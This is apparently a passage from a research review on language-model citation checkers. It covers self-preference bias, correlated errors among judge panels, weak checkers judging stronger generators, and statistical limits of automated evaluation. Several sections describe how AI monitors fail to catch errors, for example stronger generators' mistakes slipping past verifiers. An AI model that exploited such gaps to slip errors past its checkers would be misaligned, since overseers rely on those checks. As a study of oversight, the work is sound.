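Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such effect when they offered models a correction. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing everything in capitals. A program, rather than a model, confirmed each mistake and its fix. The models rejected good fixes to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, and other models rejected the same fixes 20.4% of the time. With 85 drafts, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers can't rule out effects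 smaller than about 13 percentage points. The other models rejected anywhere from 9% to 44% of the fixes, depending on whose drafts they saw.

The two findings are compatible, because a model may readily accept a correction and still not notice on its own that it needs one. Guey and Bougault gave the model a specific correction, while a checker has to find the problem without help.

Research on judges that compare two pieces of writing also gives mixed results. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in seven languages against human preferences. The judge favored its own model family's responses in nine of the 12 pairings with a generator from that family, particularly on overall quality and naturalness. People had rated 72% of the truthfulness comparisons as ties, which left less room for favoritism to appear there. For image captions, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model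 Preference Bias* (2026) reports that all the models tested favored their own captions to some degree, though GPT-4o's preference was relatively weak.

Żatuchin instead found that models share a preference for AI writing. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin re-analyzed 21,828 of the models' choices and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's overall preference for AI writing (plausible range −0.8 to 4.6). The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

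A model can also be justified in favoring its own answers, because a strong model's answers are often better. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which this justified most of the self-preference that strong judges showed on verifiable tasks. Style explains some of the rest. According to Żatuchin's survey, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

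### When the passage is in front of the checker

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions that models answered from memory. Goel and colleagues' judges had no source to consult, so they had no way to detect an error they shared with another model. A support checker can compare the claim with the passage, so the figures from these studies can't serve as estimates for citation checking.

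Still, models share mistakes even about text they can read. One of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, RTE, asks whether a statement follows from a short passage, which is close to support checking. Another, TruthfulQA, tests common misconceptions without a passage. With the same adjustment for saying yes too often, pairs of models both accepted 20.7% of the false claims in RTE and 21.0% in TruthfulQA. However, these were open models that had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, and RTE was a small set. A modern checker that reasons about the passage should make fewer errors of every kind, but the remaining ones could still overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports correlated errors among judges that were also given the passage with the statement.

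Kim and colleagues gave 20 models résumés and job descriptions and had them rate how well each résumé fitted the job. They then measured how strongly the models' deviations from a person's ratings were correlated. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This figure may overstate how much the models' errors overlap, because errors in the human ratings would also raise it. If the person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would appear too generous at once.

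*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with specialized decision models at grading text against written criteria, which also involves careful reading. The developer of Jev, one of the decision models, warns that it may read negations and the scope of a statement too literally. Yet the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort and instructions to watch for both problems. Literal reading, shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, and the study couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

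Shared misreading is therefore the mechanism most likely to carry over to citation checking. Giving the checker the passage doesn't help if it misreads the passage the same way the generator did, for example by overlooking a qualification such as "in patients without diabetes".

Shared beliefs should matter less, because the passage can contradict them, but they remain a risk when the passage doesn't address the claim. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and cite moments as support. They concluded that stronger models often answer correctly from what they learned in training and then cite moments that don't support the answer. A checker with the same background knowledge may use it to fill in the missing support and accept the citation. Some of the human judges at TREC also seem to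 have filled in missing support from their own knowledge.

Preference for familiar writing probably matters least. A support checker usually answers a narrow question about one short claim, often after another model has rewritten the claim to stand alone. According to Żatuchin's summary, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that models favored their own passages when the prompt concerned style but not when they used the passages for facts. For a similar reason, Onweller and colleagues had their judges assess specific factual criteria instead of overall quality, and calibrated them through human review.

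A research assistant that verifies its citations at the end of the same conversation risks being lenient toward its own earlier turn. Giving the model the claim and passage in a fresh conversation should remove most of this leniency and takes almost no extra effort, but the model will still misread whatever it misread before.

### Direct tests on citations

Wan and colleagues tested whether an automatic scorer favors citations from its own model family. Two Gemini models and two Qwen models each answered the same 20 questions about videos, and people judged whether the cited moments supported each fact. An automatic scorer that used only Gemini models ranked the four models in the same order as people did. When Gemini 3 Pro did all the scoring, it gave its own answers 40.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 44.7. Wan and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic bias within the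 family.

Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Across the two video collections, human scores averaged about 33 for Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers about 7 points higher than humans did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 4 points higher. This could be favoritism or general leniency, and comparing its scores for the Qwen answers with the human scores would help show which. The matching order is also limited evidence, since a random ranking of four systems would match the human ranking 1 time in 24.

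The study couldn't compare Gemini with an outside judge of support either. In one version, a GPT model took over finding checkable sentences and splitting them into facts. But a Gemini model always decided whether the cited moments supported each fact, because the GPT model couldn't process video and audio directly.

The video audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gives a better comparison, although they designed it for another purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the claims, and checkers from three companies judged them. Gemini 3 Flash, which belongs to the same family as the generator, was the only checker that caught every claim one annotator considered unsupported. It should have done worst if sharing a family caused false acceptances.

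However, that annotator's sample contained only about 50 claims that Gemini had approved. If 2% of Gemini's approvals were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no wrong ones about 36% of the time, yet Gemini would have approved around 200 bad claims across the audit's 11,943. The result makes strong favoritism within the family unlikely, but it can't rule out a small set of shared errors.

In the legal study by Qian and colleagues, one model both drafted the answers and checked them, and nearly a third of the claims it approved in the sample were bad. Shared error may have contributed, but so may the difficulty of the material and the model's fairly small size. Without a second checker on the same claims, there is no way to separate these explanations.

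A convincing test would use the crossed design that Żatuchin analyzed, with citations instead of product descriptions. Several models would each write cited answers, and people would label the citations without seeing any model's verdict. Each model would then check all the models' bad citations, including its own, in a fresh conversation. The researchers would have to adjust for how hard each error is to catch and how lenient each checker is before testing whether models miss their own errors more often.

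A hundred bad citations from each generator would be enough to distinguish a false-acceptance rate of 5% from one of 25%. But if 5% of citations are bad, people would have to label about 10,000 citations to find a hundred bad ones for each of five generators.

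## Whether several checkers, or checkers from other developers, solve the problem

Checkers from other developers might catch errors that a checker misses because it resembles the generator. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen-Plus splits a news summary into claims, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat judge them. Qwen-Plus has no vote, so no model judges claims that it prepared.

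The hope behind such panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who analyzed jury votes in 1785. If each judge is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. If each judge gives the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time.

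### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested a panel of models on a task close to support checking. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of short texts on whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

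The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of "effective votes" with a formula from survey statistics. Give each judge an error score of 1 when wrong and 0 when right. If the scores of k judges have the same variance v and each pair has correlation φ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

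n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be worth three independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel beat its members' average accuracy of 67.5%, so it offers some protection to someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

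All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). They were all wrong on the other 29, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on three other collections, and each time the best judge did better alone:

| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Effective votes |
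|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, main test | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.18 |
| Entailment, second collection | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 1.99 |

Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using judges from different developers didn't help much either. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and about 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

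The main test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary citations. Kohli drew equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among human annotators, so the sample contains many contested pairs. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the high-disagreement third. Several models may give the same defensible answer to such a pair and all be marked wrong, which raises both their error rates and the correlation between their errors. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole problem, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

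Newer models haven't changed this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on samples from the same three language-inference collections. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, this comparison favors people because the gold label is the majority human label, so a misreading shared by most annotators is counted as correct.

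### Pairing checkers from different families

Gorbett and colleagues directly studied the errors that matter most for oversight, false claims that two models both accept. They tested 15 models from five families, examining both the models' written verdicts and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted hardly changed (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). With a second type, the correlation also fell across families, from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

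The benefit is small because correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors. Picking the least correlated pair can therefore make results worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the two least correlated checkers both accepted 12.8% of the false claims, about twice the best pair's 6.3%, because they were less accurate.

Improving accuracy made more difference. Replacing written verdicts with the first type of probe lowered the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

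A second checker can expose a mistake by the better one only where it doesn't make the same mistake. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims, the share exposed is

1 − joint error / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and both wrongly accept the same 2.5%. Disagreement between them then exposes half of the better checker's errors (1 − 2.5/5). If their errors were independent, it would expose 90%. Disagreement between the probes exposed, on average, between 39% and 43% of the better probe's errors, so the other probe missed most of them too. On RTE, the entailment set, disagreement typically exposed about half of the better checker's errors for probes but only 16% for written verdicts, partly because the models answered yes too readily.

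Two current checkers that reason about the passage before giving a verdict might expose more of each other's errors, although step-by-step reasoning didn't make Kohli's judges more independent.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring shared errors normally requires gold labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of them without labels. They gave each model two complementary claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the false one, and this shared error can be counted without knowing which claim is false. The rate of shared errors must be at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

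The test needs some care with citations, because a passage may support neither a claim nor its opposite. For example, the heart drug trial report doesn't support either "deaths fell by 30% in patients over 65" or "deaths did not fall by 30% in patients over 65". The complementary claims would have to be about the passage itself, such as "the passage gives a separate result for patients over 65" and "the passage gives no separate result for patients over 65".

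The test misses an error when both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. On RTE, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models contradicted themselves in about 30% of the shared errors, and both gave consistent wrong answers in about 25%. In the rest, only one model contradicted itself, which would be enough to flag that model but doesn't count toward the guaranteed minimum.

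Better checkers may be harder to test this way. A checker trained to answer complementary claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, even when it is wrong. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted probes on both claims of each pair, consistent wrong answers made up as much as 73% of the shared errors on one dataset. A low rate of joint contradictions could therefore mean either that two checkers share few errors or that the errors they share are consistent wrong answers.

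### Panels that beat their best member

A large study at Amazon had a better result. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a product's description supported a stated value, such as "color: silver". The models could answer correct, incorrect or, if the text didn't settle the matter, unknown. Seven models from different families, each with three prompts, made up 21 judges for 12,726 products in four languages.

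The full panel was right on 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, barely more than Kohli's panel had. But Kohli's panel gained almost nothing over its best member, so we can't tell from the number of effective votes whether a panel will beat its best member.

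Using judges from different families helped more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Errors were also less correlated between judges from different families (0.34 on average) than between judges from the same family (0.53).

However, the gold labels favored the panel. Each product had an original label from the program that generated the description. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it as gold, and an expert decided only the remaining 11% of cases. The panel therefore could not be marked wrong on the other 89%, though a single judge could.

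In an audit of 400 accepted cases, an expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 of the 300 others. This suggests that about 2.1% of all products had a wrong gold label that the panel shared. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge would gain accuracy on the affected products it had judged correctly and lose accuracy on those where it had made the panel's mistake. The panel would stay ahead unless the best judge had been right on roughly three-quarters of the affected products, so the panel's advantage is probably real but smaller than three points.

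Other evidence suggests that such gains are uncommon. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every combination of three models from pools of 20 to 30. The majority vote beat the strongest member in 9.95% of combinations on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions about supplied paragraphs, the task most like support checking. Many of these trios combined a strong model with two much weaker ones, which nobody would choose to do in practice. Still, every trio had questions that the strongest member got wrong and another member got right, but voting usually failed to take advantage of this.

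Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, so any two are both wrong on 3.7% of cases. A majority vote is wrong whenever at least two checkers are wrong. Adding up the three pairs gives 11.1%, but this triple-counts the cases where all three are wrong. If all three are wrong on 2% of cases, the majority's error rate is 11.1% − 2 × 2%, or 7.1%, compared with 10% for a single checker.

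With the same correlation between every pair, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 3.7% of cases. The majority's error rate would be 11.1% at the low end of that range, which is worse than any member's, and 3.7% at the high end. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that, in general, correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. No method of choosing among the panel's answers can have an error rate below that joint failure rate, because it can't pick a right answer that nobody gave. All 17 models failed on 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics set.

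### Choosing the members

If checkers made independent errors, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this and shows why it doesn't hold when errors are correlated. A second strong model that repeats the first one's mistakes may add less than a weaker model that makes different mistakes. The paper's method builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers give the most new information about the right label. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, this method did better than picking the most accurate models.

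They also derived a limit on how much adding models can reduce errors. In their mathematical model, each checker is wrong when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the correlation between scores is the same for every pair of checkers. If each checker has an error rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.5, even an infinite panel is wrong on about 3.5% of cases, because adding models averages out their individual errors but not the ones they share.

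Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models. The panel of the most accurate models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Other replacements raised it by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel considerably more diverse. These swapped out models among the six most accurate for models ranked 15th or lower. But the same 1,000 items were used to choose these panels from thousands of candidates and to measure their accuracy, so some of the gain is probably luck. Anyone using this method for citations would need one set of gold labels to choose the panel and another to test it.

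### Disagreement as an alarm

Two checkers can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but a system can accept a citation only when both approve it and send the rest to a person. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right, and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs a look. Its researchers had accepted a faulty translation in a migration task and found the fault only because a second model, which they were trying for cost reasons, produced a different result.

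A second model can help detect errors even if it is no stronger than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), by Gorbett and Jana, ran the first model's answer through a second model once, without generating text, and measured the second model's uncertainty. This predicted errors better than comparable measures of the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of the same size but a different design was enough on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but a stronger model helped more on open-ended factual questions. Neither task included a source passage to check, so the signal may work differently on citations.

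In the PwC benchmark by Leung and colleagues, disagreement among six checkers flagged 18% of the citations for closer attention. This method can find only errors on which the checkers differ, and their agreement doesn't establish that the remaining citations are correct. In *L-MARS* (2025), which audits the citations in AI-written legal answers, Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the same 57 claims and agreed with a kappa of 0.683, above the project's threshold of 0.55. But when people checked 65 items without seeing the models' verdicts, the result fell below the researchers' preset standard.

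Checkers can also disagree because they use different thresholds, as in the five-checker comparison by Goo and colleagues. They argue that a vote among such checkers doesn't solve this, because finding the right threshold requires gold labels.

### When a second checker is worth its cost

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 citations, 50 of them bad. If it wrongly approves 20% of the bad citations and wrongly rejects 4% of the good ones, it lets 10 bad citations through and raises 38 false alarms. Now suppose both this checker and a second one with the same error rates must approve each citation. If the second checker catches 40% of the bad citations the first missed, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for probes, it stops four of the 10, leaving six. If the false alarms overlap to the same extent, it also adds about 15 false alarms, for a total of about 53.

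A single checker that wrongly approved 12% of bad citations, with the same 4% false-alarm rate, would also let six through, without the extra false alarms. It would be the better choice if it cost no more than the two together. The first checker might also get down to six on its own with a stricter threshold, which would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The pair should therefore be compared with the best single checker, with its threshold set to produce the same number of false alarms. The panel studies mostly compare accuracy at fixed settings, so they don't show which would miss fewer errors.

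Running a second checker often costs less than having a person review its rejections. Scarinci and colleagues paid $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts, so 1,000 extra verdicts would cost about a dollar, though longer passages would cost more. If a person spends a minute on each of the 19 additional rejections in the example, that review costs more than the second checker. The expense may still be worthwhile for medical claims, where four bad citations could do real harm.

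Adding a second checker makes the most sense when the first is already the most accurate one available. If a clearly more accurate checker exists, switching to it is likely to remove more shared errors than pairing two weaker ones. Using several checkers also helps when there are too few gold labels to tell which is best, since a vote among them is usually more accurate than a typical checker in the group. Between candidates of similar accuracy, one from another developer is a sensible choice, but only a test on labeled bad citations can show whether it catches what the first checker misses.

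## Whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger system

The best available checker may be less capable than the system it checks. People may use a small checker because it costs less to run, and when a company releases a new leading model, every checker from another developer may be weaker. A weaker checker can still catch errors, because comparing a claim with a passage takes less skill than finding the passage and writing the answer. But some claims are as hard to check as to write, and stronger systems seem to make errors that are harder to spot. There is also a mathematical limit on how much human labeling a weaker checker can save in estimating a system's overall error rate.

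### Why checking can be easier than writing

To write the claim about the heart drug, the generator has to find the right trial, read the report and decide what follows from it. The checker only has to decide whether a given passage supports the claim. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to confirm by multiplication. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) says false claims are easy to detect when they conflict with their cited evidence, but that detecting other false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

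The SciFact comparison by Goo and colleagues supports the optimistic view, because small checkers separated good citations from bad about as well as a large one did. They measured this by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The 3-billion-parameter AttrScore-3B scored 0.88, the far larger GPT-4o scored 0.87, and the entailment classifier DeBERTa-NLI scored 0.90. With only 208 pairs, the plausible ranges for AttrScore-3B (0.84 to 0.93) and GPT-4o (0.82 to 0.92) overlap almost completely, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

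In one example, a Gemma 4 model at least eight times the size of AttrScore-3B wrote that a kind of fine-tuning may need further alignment training to work best. The passage it cited only compared fine-tuning with retrieval. AttrScore-3B rejected the citation, and doing so required no knowledge of alignment training.

However, SciFact dates from 2020, so no current generator wrote its claims. The advantage also disappears when the question gets broader. On 843 cases labeled by whether a study's conclusion was yes or no, the checker agreed with the labels at a rate close to chance (kappa 0.02). Goo and colleagues expected this because their checker judges support, not whether a conclusion is correct.

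Small checkers fell somewhat further behind in a wider test. Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous examples and fixed wrong labels in their 14 benchmarks, then scored a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck at 81.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4, both without worked examples in their prompts. MiniCheck had ranked above o1 before the clean-up, so faulty labels had made the small checker look better than it was.

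*Hard2Verify* (2025) concludes that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as generators. Three leading models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. But a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models checked better than that. Each model was also checking a generator of its own strength, not a stronger one.

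### Claims that are harder to check

Some claims rest on several documents. Suppose an answer states that the heart drug prevents more deaths than an older drug, and cites two trials. In one trial, deaths were 30% lower on the heart drug than on placebo, and in the other they were 20% lower on the older drug than on placebo. Neither passage alone supports the comparison, so a checker that reads one passage at a time will reject it. A checker that reads both has to combine them and notice that the comparison is only fair if the two trials had similar patients. Seo and colleagues tested checkers on claims like this, which need several steps of reasoning, and the small MiniCheck model did much worse than o1. Training MiniCheck on artificial multi-step examples improved its performance considerably without making it worse on other material.

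Checkers can also miss errors in calculation. Suppose a trial report gives 100 deaths among 1,000 patients on placebo and 70 among 1,000 on the drug, and an answer claims that the drug saves one life for every 30 patients treated. The correct figure is about 33, which is 1,000 divided by 30, but a checker that looks for matching numbers could easily approve the claim because there were 30 fewer deaths. Small checkers do better when they reason before answering. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a checker with 1 billion parameters that writes a short rationale before its verdict and was 20.6 percentage points more accurate than a version without the rationale. Some of the weakness of small checkers therefore comes from how people train and use them rather than from their size.

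Other claims depend on expert inference. Suppose a passage states that the kidneys clear a drug and that the trial excluded patients with severe kidney disease. An answer cites the passage to support the claim that such patients may need a lower dose. A literal checker would reject the citation because the passage doesn't discuss doses for these patients. A pharmacologist might accept it, knowing that a drug cleared by the kidneys builds up when they fail. Deciding whether the inference is sound takes about as much expertise as making it. Human judges also disagree over background knowledge. In a fifth of the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found, the judgment depended on knowledge missing from the document.

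*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) tested models on medical inferences like these. Models checking answers were often more than 70% accurate, even on types of problem where the models answering were less than 50% accurate. But a checker that rejected every answer would score 70% if 70% of the answers were wrong, so this accuracy doesn't by itself show that the checkers could tell right answers from wrong ones. On problems where several clinical factors interact, the checkers were only 20–60% accurate.

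Finally, an answer can mislead even when every claim in it has support. Suppose it reads: "In one trial, deaths were 30% lower on the drug. A larger trial has since tested it in 8,000 patients." Each sentence has full support from its own citation, but the answer omits that the larger trial found no benefit, and most readers would assume that both trials favored the drug. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes a completeness score that measures whether the claims split from a text together still entail it. These two claims would pass, because the missing result was never in the answer.

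A more capable checker would also approve both sentences, since each is accurate and the checker is given only one claim and one passage at a time. To catch the omission, it would need the whole answer and both trial reports, and would have to determine what a fair summary would include. That is close to writing the answer, so checking would no longer be much easier than answering. Goo and colleagues leave this kind of selective citation to future work.

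### Stronger systems make less obvious errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues, working with OpenAI, studied whether labels from weaker models could improve stronger ones. More recently, researchers have examined whether a fixed judge can still recognize errors as the systems it judges improve.

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, on problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. A verifier saw the problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about it, and accepted or rejected it without seeing the right answer. Verifiers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them. In all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those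 from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches a wrong answer.

GPT-4o verified the output of weak generators better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, but the gap narrowed as the generators improved, because both verifiers missed more errors. A weak checker may therefore be a good substitute for a strong one mainly when the generator is strong and both checkers perform poorly. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying, but on the hardest problems solving skill made little difference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that other studies also disagree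 about how closely the two skills are related.

These verifiers had a harder task than a support checker does. They usually solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake. A support checker doesn't have to produce an answer, because the evidence is in the passage. Mistakes in the answer keys may also exaggerate the fall from 68% to 17%, since some of a strong model's "wrong" solutions could be correct.

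Still, the explanation could apply to citations. A weak generator might cite a passage on the wrong subject, while a strong one is more likely to cite the right trial and get one qualification wrong.

### How judges age

Many checkers learn from examples of other models' output, and those examples go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They divided the models that wrote the solutions, called generators, into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50% and was mostly newer. For each group, they trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three models. Each test item paired a right and a wrong solution by the same generator, and the judge had to pick the right one.

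All nine judges trained on the weak generators' solutions did worse on the strong generators' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training new judges on the strong generators' solutions raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The original judges did worse even though nobody had trained the strong generators to fool them.

Eight of the nine judges trained on the strong group did worse on the *weak* group's solutions, which suggests that unfamiliar writing is a problem in itself. The strong group's solutions might also be harder to judge. If the two effects are additive, unfamiliarity would account for about 2.6 points of the 3.6-point average drop and difficulty for about one point.

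Updating an old judge also worked. When Singh and colleagues trained three of the judges further on the strong group's solutions, the gap between the judges' accuracy on old and new solutions shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9, from 3.2 to 0.8, and from 1.6 to 0.4. New questions were a bigger problem than new generators. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

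A drop of a few points is much smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues found, partly because choosing between a right and a wrong solution is easier than judging one alone. The strong group also had only about twice the weak group's success rate, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025. Refreshing a citation checker would take more work than refreshing these judges did, because mathematics problems come with answer keys. For citations, people would have to label the new generator's output, which can be slow. The difficult examples that Seo and colleagues inspected by hand took about four minutes each, and two annotators at first agreed on only 52.4% of them.

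### Correcting a checker's average

Even an imperfect checker could help estimate what share of a system's citations support its claims, but counting the checker's approvals can give a misleading figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with gold labels 90% of the time can misstate a system's score by as much as ten percentage points. Because the judge can overstate one system's score and understate another's, only systems more than 20 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly.

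The usual remedy is to correct the checker's average with a small set of trusted human labels. Suppose 95% of a system's citations support their claims, and the checker is right 90% of the time on both good and bad citations. On a large set of unlabeled citations, it approves 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. People then label a random sample of 400 and accept 380 (95%), while the checker approves 344 of the same 400 (86%). The checker's approval rate is nine percentage points too low on the sample, so adding nine points to its 86% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 95%.

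This removes the bias, but the nine-point correction is uncertain because it comes from only 400 citations. In this example, that uncertainty makes the corrected estimate no more precise than one based on about 207 human labels alone, and the person would have got a better estimate by ignoring the checker.

A better method gives the checker a weight, w:

estimate = human approval rate in the sample + w × (checker's approval rate in the pile − checker's approval rate in the sample)

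With w = 0, the checker has no influence, and with w = 1, the formula gives the full correction above. If the checker approves more of the sample than of the pile, the sample probably contains too many good citations by luck, so the estimate should come down a little. In the example, the best weight is about 0.32.

With the best weight and a very large pile, each human label counts for

gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

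labels, where r is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the gold labels, both coded as 1 for "supported" and 0 for "not supported". If the two are unrelated, r is 0 and the gain is 1, so the checker adds nothing. For yes-or-no verdicts,

r² = b / (1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a × (1 − a))

where b is the share of citations that hold, p is the share of good citations that the checker approves, and a is its overall approval rate. In the example, r² is 19 × 0.04² / (0.86 × 0.14), or about 0.25. The gain is about 1.34, so 400 human labels count for about 535. The margin of error shrinks from about ±2.1 percentage points to ±1.8.

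Running the checker on more citations can't raise the gain further. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better using only randomly chosen labels and yes-or-no verdicts. Chaganty and colleagues proposed an equivalent method in 2018 and found that it saved only about 10% with the automatic measures of the time, some of which scored text by its word overlap with a reference.

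### The limit of a factor of two

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns judges that are no more accurate than the system they judge. Let A be the judge's agreement rate with the gold labels and b the system's true score. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then r² is at most 0.5, and the gain is at most 2. For citations, A is the share of this system's citations on which the checker matches the gold label, and b is the share that hold. In the example, A is 90% and b is 95%, so the limit applies. At best, the checker could have made 400 labels count for 800.

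Whether the limit applies depends on accuracy on these citations, not on either model's size or general ability. A huge checker that is right on 90% of them is subject to the limit, while a tiny one that is right on 97% of both kinds is not, and would make 400 labels count for about 980. Dorner and colleagues intend their theorem for tasks where judging is about as hard as doing, and they name easier judging as one way past the limit. A more general version of the theorem covers checkers that make fewer mistakes than the system. If the checker makes half as many, the gain is at most a factor of 4.

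But the better the generator, the more accurate the checker needs to be. In the table, the checker is 90% accurate on both good and bad citations, and only the generator changes.

| Citations that hold | r² | What 400 human labels count for |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 855 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 656 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 535 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 428 |

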